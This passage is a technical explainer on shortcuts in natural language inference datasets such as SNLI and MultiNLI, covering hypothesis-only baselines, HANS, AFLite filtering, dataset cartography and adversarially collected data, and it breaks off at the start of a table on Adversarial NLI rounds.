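# Removing dataset shortcuts in natural language inference: filtering, counterfactual data, residual learning and adversarial training compared

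## What is a shortcut in an inference dataset, and how is one detected?

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Assuming the premise is true, it decides whether the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). Older papers call the task recognizing textual entailment. Researchers have long used it to test language understanding, because the right answer can depend on word meaning, quantities, tense, belief or the reference of a pronoun.

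One premise from SNLI, the Stanford dataset that much of this research relies on, reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It comes with three hypotheses. "There are at least three people on a loading dock" follows from the premise. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" may or may not be true. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts the premise.

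Someone who hadn't seen the premise could make a fair guess at all three labels, because the first hypothesis is vague about who is there, the second adds a motive that no photo caption would mention, and the third contains "not". A shortcut is a feature of this kind, which predicts the label in one dataset but not in the task at large. Other names for it in papers are "bias", "artifact" and "spurious correlation". A model that has learned the shortcut will do well on test data collected in the same way but badly on data collected differently. Debiasing means changing the data or the training to try to prevent this.

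### Where the cues come from

Crowd workers made it possible for SNLI to be much larger than earlier hand-labelled sets, which had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk produced 570,152 pairs. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. The researchers then collected four more labels per pair for about a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these.

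In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used nearly the same procedure to build MultiNLI (also called MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten genres of American English, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls. The training data cover only five of these genres. The test data have a "matched" part from those five and a "mismatched" part from the other five.

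Annotators who repeatedly write three sentences to order develop habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for these habits by computing the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))]. The value is high when a word appears with a label more often than expected by chance. Words like "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were associated with contradiction, as was "sleeping", which is incompatible with almost any activity in a caption. Neutral hypotheses had added modifiers and superlatives, or a cause or purpose introduced by a word such as "because". Entailed hypotheses replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" and "guitar" with "instrument".

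Some of these patterns may come from the instructions that Bowman and colleagues gave their workers. The worked example described two dogs running through a field and gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption. Both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI. The example neutral caption had puppies running "to catch a stick", which is a purpose clause.

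The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer, probably because workers often wrote an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory pairs. This difference is the origin of the overlap shortcut, in which a model predicts entailment because the words match.

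These patterns don't make any single example wrong; the bamboo seller's three hypotheses are all labeled correctly. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a person who inspects examples one by one cannot catch such patterns, because they appear only in the aggregate, which is what a learning algorithm works on.

### What the hypothesis alone gives away

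The standard way to measure the problem is to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. If the label depended on both sentences, this hypothesis-only model should do little better than always guessing the most frequent label, which is right about 34% of the time on SNLI. Three groups ran this experiment independently in 2018: Gururangan and colleagues; Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*; and Tsuchiya, in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*.

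| Source | Classifier, given the hypothesis only | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy, matched / mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText (words and word pairs) | 67.0% | 53.9% / 52.3% |
| Poliak and colleagues | InferSent (recurrent neural network) | 69.0% | 55.5% / 55.2% |
| Tsuchiya | naive Bayes (single words) | 63.3% | not run |
| Most frequent label | none | 34.3% | 35.4% / 35.2% |

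Even naive Bayes, which multiplies the probabilities of individual words, nearly doubles the baseline. So the signal in SNLI is strong and comes mostly from individual words. MultiNLI's wider range of genres weakened this signal but did not remove it.

Free writing by crowd workers is the likely source of the cues in SNLI and MultiNLI, but other procedures can leave cues too. Tsuchiya compared SNLI with SICK, an older dataset that also draws on Flickr photo captions and has much the same vocabulary, but whose sentences were derived by rule. On SICK, the hypothesis-only model scored 56.7%, the same as the baseline. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and it beat the baseline on six. One of those six was generated automatically from annotations of semantic roles, and there the model reached 86.6%, above the best published result for any model (80.6%).

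Stronger classifiers can predict more labels from the hypothesis alone. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, reached up to 61.7% accuracy on MultiNLI this way with T5, a large pretrained model. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses this diagnostic, with ELECTRA, another pretrained model.

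### Test sets that break the cue

A hypothesis-only model also makes it easy to build a harder test. Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy subset, which their classifier got right, and a hard subset, which it got wrong. The hard subset of SNLI is known as SNLI-hard. They then tested three of the best models at the time, trained in the usual way on both sentences. The strongest, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy subset and 72.7% on the hard subset. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. When Tsuchiya split SNLI with naive Bayes, the accuracy of one simple recurrent network fell from 87.8% to 57.8%.

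When a hard subset is used to judge a remedy, the scores depend on which classifier made the split, so results on two versions of "SNLI-hard" may not be comparable. The split can also reverse the cue. Most contradictions containing "no" land in the easy subset, so in the hard subset "no" mostly accompanies the other two labels. A model that had learned the reverse of the shortcut would score higher there.

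Overlap needs a different test, because a classifier that never sees the premise cannot detect it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces one called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which targets three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one before.

| Heuristic | Assumption | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." → "The doctor paid the actor." |
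| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself | "The doctor near the actor danced." → "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." → "The artist slept." |

Each of the three heuristics has five sentence templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. Each template generates 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailed. In every pair, all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. The nouns and verbs were chosen to combine plausibly in either direction, so that a model could not pick the answer based on which sentence is more likely.

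All four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were nearly perfect on the entailed half of the test pairs. On the other half they mostly scored under 10%, where chance is 50%. BERT did somewhat better on some types of pair, scoring 39% on those like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but it scored 0% when the two sentences only swapped subject and object. The training data partly explain this. MultiNLI has 2,158 examples that support the overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise only, so a model can account for them by using negation as a second cue while still relying on overlap.

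Readers need separate HANS scores for the entailed and non-entailed examples, because a model that always answers "entailment" and one that never does both get 50% overall. If a remedy raises accuracy on the non-entailed half but lowers it on the entailed half, it may have over-corrected, teaching the model to treat word overlap as evidence against entailment without improving its inference.

The third kind of test is based on errors a model has made. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, read 100 matched examples that the best sentence-encoding model for MultiNLI had misclassified. They attributed 29% of the errors to misleading word overlap (too much or too little) and 13% to negation words. They used these findings to generate "stress tests" automatically. Competence tests replace a word with its antonym or alter a number,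 and noise tests introduce spelling errors. Distraction tests, which are the closest to shortcuts, add a statement that is always true to one of the sentences, which cannot change the relation between them. They appended "and true is true" to every hypothesis to change the word overlap, "and false is not true" to add a negation, and "and true is true" five times to the premise to change the sentences' relative lengths.

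The model behind the error analysis fell from 74.2% accuracy to 47.2% on the overlap test, which adds a harmless clause, and to 39.5% on the negation test, which adds a similar clause containing "not". The harmless clause lowered accuracy by 27 points, and the version with the negation lowered it by about 8 more. For the other five models, the extra loss ranged from 3 to 10 points. Much of the drop on the negation test may therefore come from the oddity of the sentences and only part of it from the negation shortcut, even though human annotators still agreed with the original label on 91% of the overlap examples they checked. To narrow down such failures, the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) describes training the model further on part of the stress test to find out whether it lacked examples of the phenomenon or cannot capture it at all.

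### A formal definition

All these tests share an idea that He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, put into symbols. Let x be a pair of sentences and y its label. Suppose that x has two components: g(x), what the sentences mean, and b(x), surface features such as the presence of "not". Suppose also that the two are independent once the label is fixed. Then the joint probability in the training data factors as

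p(x, y) = p(g(x) | y) · p(y | b(x)) · p(b(x)).

Write q for the same probabilities in the data on which the model will have to work. The link between label and meaning stays put, p(g(x) | y) = q(g(x) | y). The surface features may be just as common as before, p(b(x)) = q(b(x)). What changes is how the label depends on them:

p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x)).

A feature for which this holds is a dataset bias, or in the terms used here a shortcut.

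The factorization implies that a model fitted to the training data weighs each label by p(g(x) | y) · p(y | b(x)). Suppose a pair's hypothesis contains "not", and the meaning of the pair favours entailment over contradiction by three to one. If 80% of training hypotheses with "not" are contradictions and 10% are entailments, the weights for entailment and contradiction are in the ratio 0.3 to 0.8, so the model answers "contradiction". Among users who write "not" equally often with every label, the second factor would cancel and the right answer would be entailment.

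Under this definition, the problem is the relation between feature and label, not the feature itself. For example, "I love dogs" does not contradict "I don't love cats", but a model needs the "don't" to determine that, so stripping negation from the text would remove information the task depends on. The definition is also relative to some q, which nobody has at training time. He and colleagues accept that the problem has no solution without prior knowledge of what b(x) might be, and they use such knowledge in residual learning, which trains a model to predict what the known cues cannot. A stricter view does not use q and counts every correlation between a single word and a label as a shortcut.

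The independence assumption is weak because real text does not divide neatly into g and b. The word "not", for example, is a surface feature but also contributes to the meaning of a sentence. He and colleagues warn that such features mix useful information with superficial cues.

### Two cautions about hypothesis-only models

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only model fails on it. Feng and colleagues showed this with deliberately artificial data. They copied each SNLI example three times, once per label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. No hypothesis-only model can beat chance on this data, because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a model that sees both sentences can read the label from the premise without doing any inference. A premise-only model would detect this shortcut, so they built a second version in which neither sentence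 reveals the label on its own. In that version, code word A in the premise means entailment when B is in the hypothesis, neutral with D and contradiction with F, and other code words follow the same pattern.

They then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A BERT model reached 70.1% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% with the last noun of the premise added. The extra noun allowed it to solve 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. Given "camera", for instance, the model correctly classified "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. The nearest training examples had children smiling at cameras. Some of the gain may be legitimate, since a noun carries a little information about the scene, but no human would infer a contradiction from "camera".

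The opposite error is to conclude from a successful hypothesis-only model that full models ignore the premise. Tsuchiya came close to this error when he replaced every premise word with an "unknown" symbol and found that a network trained on full pairs still got 66.0% of the easy examples right. He inferred that the network was using only the hypothesis on those examples. Elazar and colleagues object to this kind of test in general, because removing part of the input gives a model something unlike its training data, and its behaviour may not carry over to ordinary pairs.

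Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, kept the input natural. They took SNLI examples whose label a hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had guessed correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, which was set in a lush green field. In the new premise the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that accuracy was consistently above 70%. The average over the six is about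 73%, against 91% on the normal test set. So the model does use the premise, though less reliably when the hypothesis alone suggests a different label.

How far this holds depends on the dataset. Elazar and colleagues automated the test by pairing each hypothesis with a random premise, which should make the correct answer neutral, and counting how often a model that had first given another answer changed it. Models trained on RTE, a small older dataset with weak hypothesis cues, changed their answers 97% to 100% of the time. Models trained on MultiNLI did so only 46.9% to 81.8% of the time, so the title of Srikanth and Rudinger's paper claims too much. Models still have to be tested directly, because strong cues in a dataset don't establish that a model relies on them. Reading comprehension models changed their answers over 95% of the time, even though the question alone revealed a lot about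 the answer. The random-premise test would also miss models that rely on word overlap, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis.

### Three tests of removal

It follows that "the shortcut is gone" can mean three different things, and a remedy may achieve one without the others.

1. Is the cue still predictive in the data? A hypothesis-only model, trained afresh on the altered dataset, can answer this for cues in the hypothesis. Overlap and other cues that span both sentences need their own check.
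2. Does the cue still drive the model's answers? Hard subsets, HANS and the stress tests address this from outside. The cleanest evidence comes from changing the cue and nothing else. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, does so by moving one cue within the same record while the error stays where it was, so that any change in the verdict comes from the cue.
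3. Can the cue still be read from the model's representations, the vectors into which it turns a sentence? Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on those vectors while the model itself stays frozen.

The third test is the hardest to interpret. As He and colleagues note, Gonen and Goldberg found existing removal methods insufficient even for gender, which is often plainly irrelevant to the prediction. It is not obvious that a model should pass this test for negation at all. A model has to represent the "not" to understand "A woman is not taking money", so a probe will detect it whether or not the word still makes the model more likely to predict contradiction.

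## Does deleting the most predictable examples remove the shortcut?

A model cannot learn a cue that doesn't predict the label in its training data. Adversarial filtering is meant to automatically produce data in which shortcuts don't predict the label. Researchers use simple classifiers to find the examples that are easiest to get right, then replace or delete them. They don't have to identify the cue in advance. Other filters target a known cue, for instance by deleting every pair that a hypothesis-only model labels correctly, or by deleting examples until no single word correlates with a label.

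### Replacing easy wrong answers

Adversarial filtering began with multiple-choice questions. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 such questions, from video captions. A model reads one caption and the start of the next, then picks the most likely of four endings. The task is looser than labelling entailment because the right ending only has to be plausible, but it has a similar weakness. If the wrong endings differ in style from the right one, a model can pick the right one without reading the context.

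One of the four endings usually comes from the real caption, and the others come from a language model that generated 1,023 candidates per question. In each round, the researchers trained classifiers on a random 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones, using only stylistic features such as length, word choice and the order of common words. In the other 20%, they replaced wrong endings that the classifiers easily rejected with candidates that the classifiers scored as more likely to be real. Over the rounds, the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then removed generated endings that were too plausible to count as wrong. People got 88% of the final questions right, and the best models of the time got under 60%.

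BERT soon raised that to 86.7%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that much of this score did not depend on the context. BERT still chose the right ending 74.8% of the time when it saw only the endings, and 60.4% when the words of each ending were also shuffled. Guessing would give 25%. The filter had removed the stylistic cues that its own classifiers could use but left others that BERT could use.

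Running the filter again with BERT did not fix this. BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75% because the endings from SWAG's language model were too different from human writing. When GPT, a stronger language model, wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. HellaSwag therefore uses GPT to write endings and BERT to filter them, and adds longer passages from the how-to site WikiHow. People scored 95.6% on it and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. Little of what BERT-Large learned from SWAG carried over to HellaSwag, where a model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6%.

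### How AFLite works

SNLI has no spare hypotheses to swap in, so a filter for it has to delete whole examples. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) does this. It was first used to build WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues then gave it a theoretical basis and tested it on SNLI in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020).

They start from a quantity called representation bias. Take a subset S of the dataset D, a fixed vector Φ(x) for each example x, and a family M of classifiers. The representation bias R(Φ, S, M) is the accuracy to expect from a classifier in M that trains on part of S and predicts the labels of the rest. The aim is to find the subset of at least n examples that minimises it:

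argmin R(Φ, S, M), over all S ⊂ D with |S| ≥ n.

There are far too many subsets to try. But R is a sum with one term per example, and each term is proportional to how often the classifiers classify that example correctly when it was not in their training data. AFLite approximates the best subset by repeatedly deleting the examples with the largest terms.

1. Train a model on a random tenth of the data and set that tenth aside for good. For SNLI this warm-up model was RoBERTa-large. Run it on every remaining pair and store the vector from its final layer as Φ(x). These vectors do not change afterwards.
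2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part of size t and a held-out part. Do this m times.
3. For each split, train a linear classifier on the training part and record its predictions on the held-out part.
4. Give each example i a predictability score p(i), the number of correct held-out predictions for i divided by the number of all held-out predictions for i.
5. Delete the k examples with the highest scores, but none with a score below a threshold τ.
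6. Return to step 2 with what is left. Stop when fewer than k examples reach τ, or when only n examples remain.

For the strictest version of SNLI, the researchers set t = 50,000, m = 64, k = 10,000 and τ = 0.75.

A round on six invented examples shows what the score picks out. Suppose there are eight splits, each with three examples for training and three held out, and that every example lands in the held-out part four times. Let τ = 0.75 and k = 2. (Real classifiers train on thousands of pairs, which is how they learn that "nobody" goes with contradiction.)

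| Premise | Hypothesis | Label in the dataset | Correct predictions | p(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man plays guitar on a stage. | Nobody is playing music. | contradiction | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Two dogs run along a beach. | Some animals are outside. | entailment | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| A woman reads a novel. | A woman reads a book. | entailment | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| A chef slices onions. | A chef slices onions because guests are coming. | neutral | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
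| A cyclist overtakes a bus. | A bus overtakes a cyclist. | contradiction | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| A man grills fish in his garden. | A man is outdoors. | neutral (a mistake) | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |

AFLite deletes the guitar pair and the dog pair. The novel pair also reaches the 0.75 threshold, but AFLite deletes at most two pairs per round (k = 2). In the next round, it makes new splits of the remaining four examples. If only the novel pair reaches the threshold this time, AFLite deletes it and stops, because it has deleted fewer than k pairs in that round.

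The first two deletions weaken two of the annotators' habits, and the filter keeps the bus pair, which a model needs to stop relying on word overlap. But the filter also deletes the novel pair, which had nothing wrong with it. The classifiers may have got it right because RoBERTa's vectors already reflect that a novel is a book. The garden pair remains because its label is wrong, and the chef pair remains with the word "because", which hints at its label.

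### SNLI after filtering

The strict version of SNLI keeps 92,000 of 550,000 training pairs. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered the development data, so the models in the last column below were evaluated on different data from those in the first two.

| Accuracy on SNLI | All data | Random 92,000 training pairs | Filtered training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
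| BERT-large | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| Word–label associations only | 54.5% | 52.0% | 41.9% |
| Human annotators | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Having less training data explains little of RoBERTa's 30-point fall, since training on a random subset of the same size lowers its score by about four points. Repeating the filtering also contributes to the fall. When the researchers deleted the most predictable examples in one pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on a set of the same size.

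The hypothesis-only row answers the question of whether the cue still predicts the label. It does, though less well. With balanced labels, guessing would give 33%, and the model gets 48.5%. The true baseline is probably somewhat higher than 33%, because the filtered set has many more neutral examples than contradictions; the paper does not give the proportions. On MultiNLI, the hypothesis-only score fell from 60.3% to 44.4% and RoBERTa's full score from 90.3% to 66.2%. (The published table has the MultiNLI and QNLI labels swapped, but the text assigns the full-model scores correctly.)

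RoBERTa gained 20.6 points from seeing the premise as well as the hypothesis before AFLite filtering, but only 14.1 afterwards. This gain should have grown if AFLite had mainly removed hypothesis cues, so it also deleted many examples that RoBERTa solved by using both sentences. Some of these may have contained shortcuts based on the pair, such as word overlap, and others may just have been easy.

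The human score, computed from the five labels that annotators had already given each development example, fell by ten points. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may have removed genuinely easy examples and call this a possible limitation of any model-based filter.

### Does the filtered data make a better model?

Filtering can make a dataset a harder benchmark, but to remedy the shortcut it must change how the trained model behaves on other data. To test this, Le Bras and colleagues used a milder filter that keeps 182,000 pairs, a third of SNLI, because more training data helps a model generalise. They trained RoBERTa-large on these pairs and tested it on HANS, the test set for the overlap shortcut. The table gives accuracy on the HANS pairs whose premise does not entail the hypothesis, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

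| HANS heuristic | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 88.4% ± 2.2 | 56.6% ± 14.7 | 94.1% ± 3.5 |
| Subsequence | 28.2% ± 3.4 | 19.6% ± 5.6 | 46.3% ± 6.0 |
| Constituent | 21.7% ± 7.1 | 13.8% ± 2.9 | 38.5% ± 15.2 |

The filtered third beats the random third by 25 to 38 points on all three heuristics, so the choice of examples matters. The evidence that it also beats the whole of SNLI is solid only for the subsequence heuristic. The gain on lexical overlap is small relative to the variation between runs, and the constituent results varied so much between runs that their average is a poor guide to any one model. After filtering, the model still gets most subsequence and constituent cases wrong.

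These scores also leave out the entailed half of HANS, so they cannot rule out over-correction. Some may have occurred, because the pairs that AFLite deleted had more word overlap than those it kept, and the filtered data lean towards the neutral label. Either could make a model less likely to predict "entailment" when the words match.

Other tests showed little change. On the distraction stress tests, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.0%. On the NLI Diagnostics, a set of handwritten pairs sorted by linguistic phenomenon, the model gained about a point on logic and lost almost three on predicate-argument structure (who did what to whom). On examples that need world knowledge, training on the random subset worked best. Filtering helped more when the model was then trained further on Adversarial NLI, a dataset of examples written to fool a model. It raised accuracy by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points on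 the dataset's three rounds, though the paper doesn't report variation between runs.

The hypothesis-only score of 48.5% therefore comes from the strict set, while the HANS gains come from the milder one, which presumably contains stronger cues.

### Can it remove any shortcut?

Le Bras and colleagues wrote in a preprint that AFLite can remove "any" spurious bias. In the published version, they claim only that it can remove examples with previously unknown biases. The definition of representation bias, R, does not support the stronger claim, because R counts a correct prediction the same way whether it came from a shortcut or from the meaning of the sentences. R also depends on the chosen features and classifiers, so a cue that linear classifiers cannot pick up from RoBERTa's vectors stays in the data.

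An experiment with artificial data shows when the method works. The researchers arranged points of two classes in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the class to a linear classifier. Before filtering, a linear classifier scored between 74% and 84%, depending on how far apart the circles were. Afterwards it scored between 50% and 54%, close to guessing, while a nonlinear classifier still scored between 71% and 91%. AFLite is guaranteed to delete the right points in this setup because the shortcut is linear and the real rule is not. That guarantee doesn't extend to SNLI, where the warm-up training has already made the label linearly predictable from RoBERTa's representations of the pairs, and those representations may partly reflect what the sentences mean.

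Examples from the paper's appendix suggest that both kinds of error happen. AFLite deleted an easy but sound pair in which a man smiles behind a food stand and the hypothesis is "A man smiles". It kept a pair in which an older gentleman speaks at a podium and the hypothesis is "A man giving a speech". The dataset labels this pair neutral, but many readers would call it entailment.

### What sits among the hard examples

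Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, offer a way to see what a filter of this kind keeps. They train a model on the whole dataset and record, after each of E passes (epochs), the probability it gives to the correct label of every training example. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability:

confidence: μᵢ = (1/E) · Σₑ pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

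variability: σᵢ = √[(1/E) · Σₑ (pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ) − μᵢ)²]

Plotting confidence against variability gives a map with three regions. Most examples are easy to learn, with high confidence and low variability. Some are hard to learn, with low confidence and low variability, because the model keeps getting them wrong. The rest are ambiguous, with high variability, because the model's predictions keep changing. AFLite computes its score differently, from linear classifiers' predictions on held-out examples, but both its score and confidence measure how reliably a model predicts the label. AFLite therefore mostly deletes examples from the easy region.

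To find out what each region contributes, the researchers trained RoBERTa-large on a third of the data at a time.

| Training data | SNLI test | NLI Diagnostics, trained on SNLI | MultiNLI matched | NLI Diagnostics, trained on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0% | 61.8% | 90.2% | 65.0% |
| Random third | 91.3% | 60.4% | 89.8% | 64.6% |
| Hardest third | 91.8% | 62.0% | 89.5% | 65.3% |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2% | 63.5% | 90.1% | 66.9% |

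Training on the most ambiguous third of the examples gave the best out-of-distribution result, with almost no loss of in-distribution accuracy. The gains are under two points, and each figure is the best of three runs, so they are suggestive at most. On WinoGrande, Swayamdipta and colleagues compared their selection directly with AFLite. The model trained on the ambiguous third scored 87.6% on a related out-of-distribution test, compared with 86.6% for the model trained on the third selected by AFLite and 86.0% for the model trained on the full data.

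Deleting too many easy examples can also stop a model from learning at all. Models trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, or less, stayed at chance accuracy even after several restarts. Replacing a tenth of that 17% with easy examples made training work again.

The problem with the hard region is instead that it contains mislabelled and ambiguous examples. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's examples and retrained the model, and its confidence on those examples dropped to a low level. They then trained a classifier to detect wrong labels from confidence alone, and it flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000 examples. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. They found that 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones.

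Faulty examples matter more as the dataset shrinks. If 76% of all 15,000 flagged examples are faulty, that is about 11,000 examples, or roughly 2% of SNLI. If they all survived a filter that keeps 92,000 examples, they would make up about 12% of the remaining data. This is an upper limit, since the filter would remove some of them. In the artificial data with flipped labels, AFLite removed most of the flipped points, presumably because the added features still agreed with the wrong label.

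A filter based on difficulty can't easily separate labelling errors from the examples worth keeping. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trained a deliberately weak model on MultiNLI and found that the examples this model confidently got wrong also fell in the hard region. These examples are worth keeping because a shortcut is most likely to fail on them, but the labelling errors are in the same region.

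### Are filtered test sets fair?

When AFLite is used to build a benchmark, the choice of warm-up model may also decide which systems look good. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered the validation sets of SNLI, MultiNLI and two commonsense question sets, using features from each of 18 pretrained models in turn. They trained the linear classifiers only on training data, then deleted the validation examples that were easy for the classifiers. They also trained each of the 18 models separately on the full training data and scored it on every filtered set.

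Stronger filter models produced harder tests for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest filter model, a large version of DeBERTa. The ranking of the models also changed from one filter to another. Part of this is noise, because on SNLI and MultiNLI the strongest filters left all the scores within a range of about ten points just above chance, where a few examples can change the order. Noise does not explain why models did especially badly on tests filtered with their own base model. On these tests, none rose in the ranking and almost all fell several places, apart from the weakest, which had no room to fall.

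The SNLI results of Le Bras and colleagues fit this pattern. RoBERTa beat BERT by 1.3 points on the original data, by 5.6 points when the filter used RoBERTa's features, and by 9.6 points when it used BERT's. RoBERTa's well-known drop from 92.6% to 62.6% was also measured on data filtered with its own features. On a version of SNLI filtered with the older ESIM model, it scored 78.9%. The penalty for being used in the filter does not necessarily reverse a large difference in ability, since BERT-Large was still the best model on HellaSwag even though it was used to filter that dataset.

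Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the filter model, the less the human annotators had agreed on the labels of the surviving examples. Some of these examples may be mislabeled and others may be open to more than one reading, but an accuracy score counts the majority label as correct in both cases. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a filtered dataset's difficulty by the model that filtered it. They suggest that combining several filter models might spread the penalty but would not solve the low agreement.

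### Hiding the shortcut or amplifying it

Another objection to filtering comes from Reif and Schwartz (2023), who argue in *Fighting Bias with Bias* that no filter will remove every cue, and that the subtle ones left behind are harder to find and study than the obvious ones were. They propose instead to test whether a model or training method can overcome shortcuts by training on examples where the shortcuts work and testing on examples where they fail. They do not recommend collecting biased data on purpose.

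One way to make the split uses a trained RoBERTa-base model to group examples with similar representations into ten clusters. Within each MultiNLI cluster, examples with the most common label count as biased and the rest as anti-biased. The biased part contains 79% of the MultiNLI training data. Training RoBERTa-large on this part alone lowered its accuracy on the ordinary test set from 90.4% to 88.4%, averaged over this and two other ways of splitting. On the anti-biased test set, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 50.5%, while training on a random sample of the same size did not lower it.

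The anti-biased test set may contain labelling errors, since a wrong label tends to put an example in the minority of its cluster. HANS avoids this problem because its labels follow from its templates. Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs fell from 56.5% to 2.9%, while accuracy on the entailed pairs stayed at 99.8%. So nearly all of the model's resistance to the overlap shortcut came from the fifth of MultiNLI that went against the majority pattern. This may also explain why AFLite helps on HANS, since deleting predictable examples gives the exceptions a larger share of the training data.

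The same kind of split lowered accuracy on datasets designed to have fewer shortcuts. Accuracy fell from 44.3% to 12.3% on Adversarial NLI and from 60.2% to 25.8% on WANLI, which people and a language model wrote together. These drops show that strong regularities remain in the datasets for a model to learn, but low scores after such a drastic cut do not prove that the full datasets mislead models.

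Reif and Schwartz then tried to improve the model trained on the biased part of MultiNLI. Keeping only the most ambiguous third of that part, as in dataset cartography, raised accuracy on the anti-biased test from 50.5% to 51.4%. A method that gives less weight to biased examples reached 50.7%. The biased part contained too few counterexamples for either method to help much. Putting back a fifth of the missing anti-biased examples closed about half the gap to a model trained on the full dataset, but even putting back 70% did not close it completely. Because each further addition helped less, they conclude that better data will not be enough without better training methods.

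## Does asking people to write examples that fool a model remove it?

A filter can only keep counterexamples to a shortcut that a dataset already contains, and MultiNLI contains few. Model-in-the-loop collection produces new ones. Writers see the model's answer as they work and earn a bonus when the model is wrong. If the model relies on a shortcut, some of them should notice and write examples where the shortcut fails. A model trained on these examples should then rely less on the shortcut.

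### The Adversarial NLI procedure

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran the largest test of this idea in natural language inference. They collected their dataset, *Adversarial NLI*, in three rounds that followed the same steps.

1. A crowd worker receives a premise of several sentences and a target label, and writes a hypothesis to fit that label.
2. The model labels the pair, and the worker sees the probability it gives to each label. If the model chooses the target label, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.
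3. If the model chooses another label, the worker explains why the model may have failed. Two other people then check the label, and a third breaks any tie. The researchers discard the pair if the disagreement remains.
4. The researchers train a new model on everything collected so far, and the next round starts with new premises.

In one pair from the second round, the premise defines melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to ranged weapons. A worker asked for a contradiction wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labeled the pair "entailment", perhaps because nearly all the words match.

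| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
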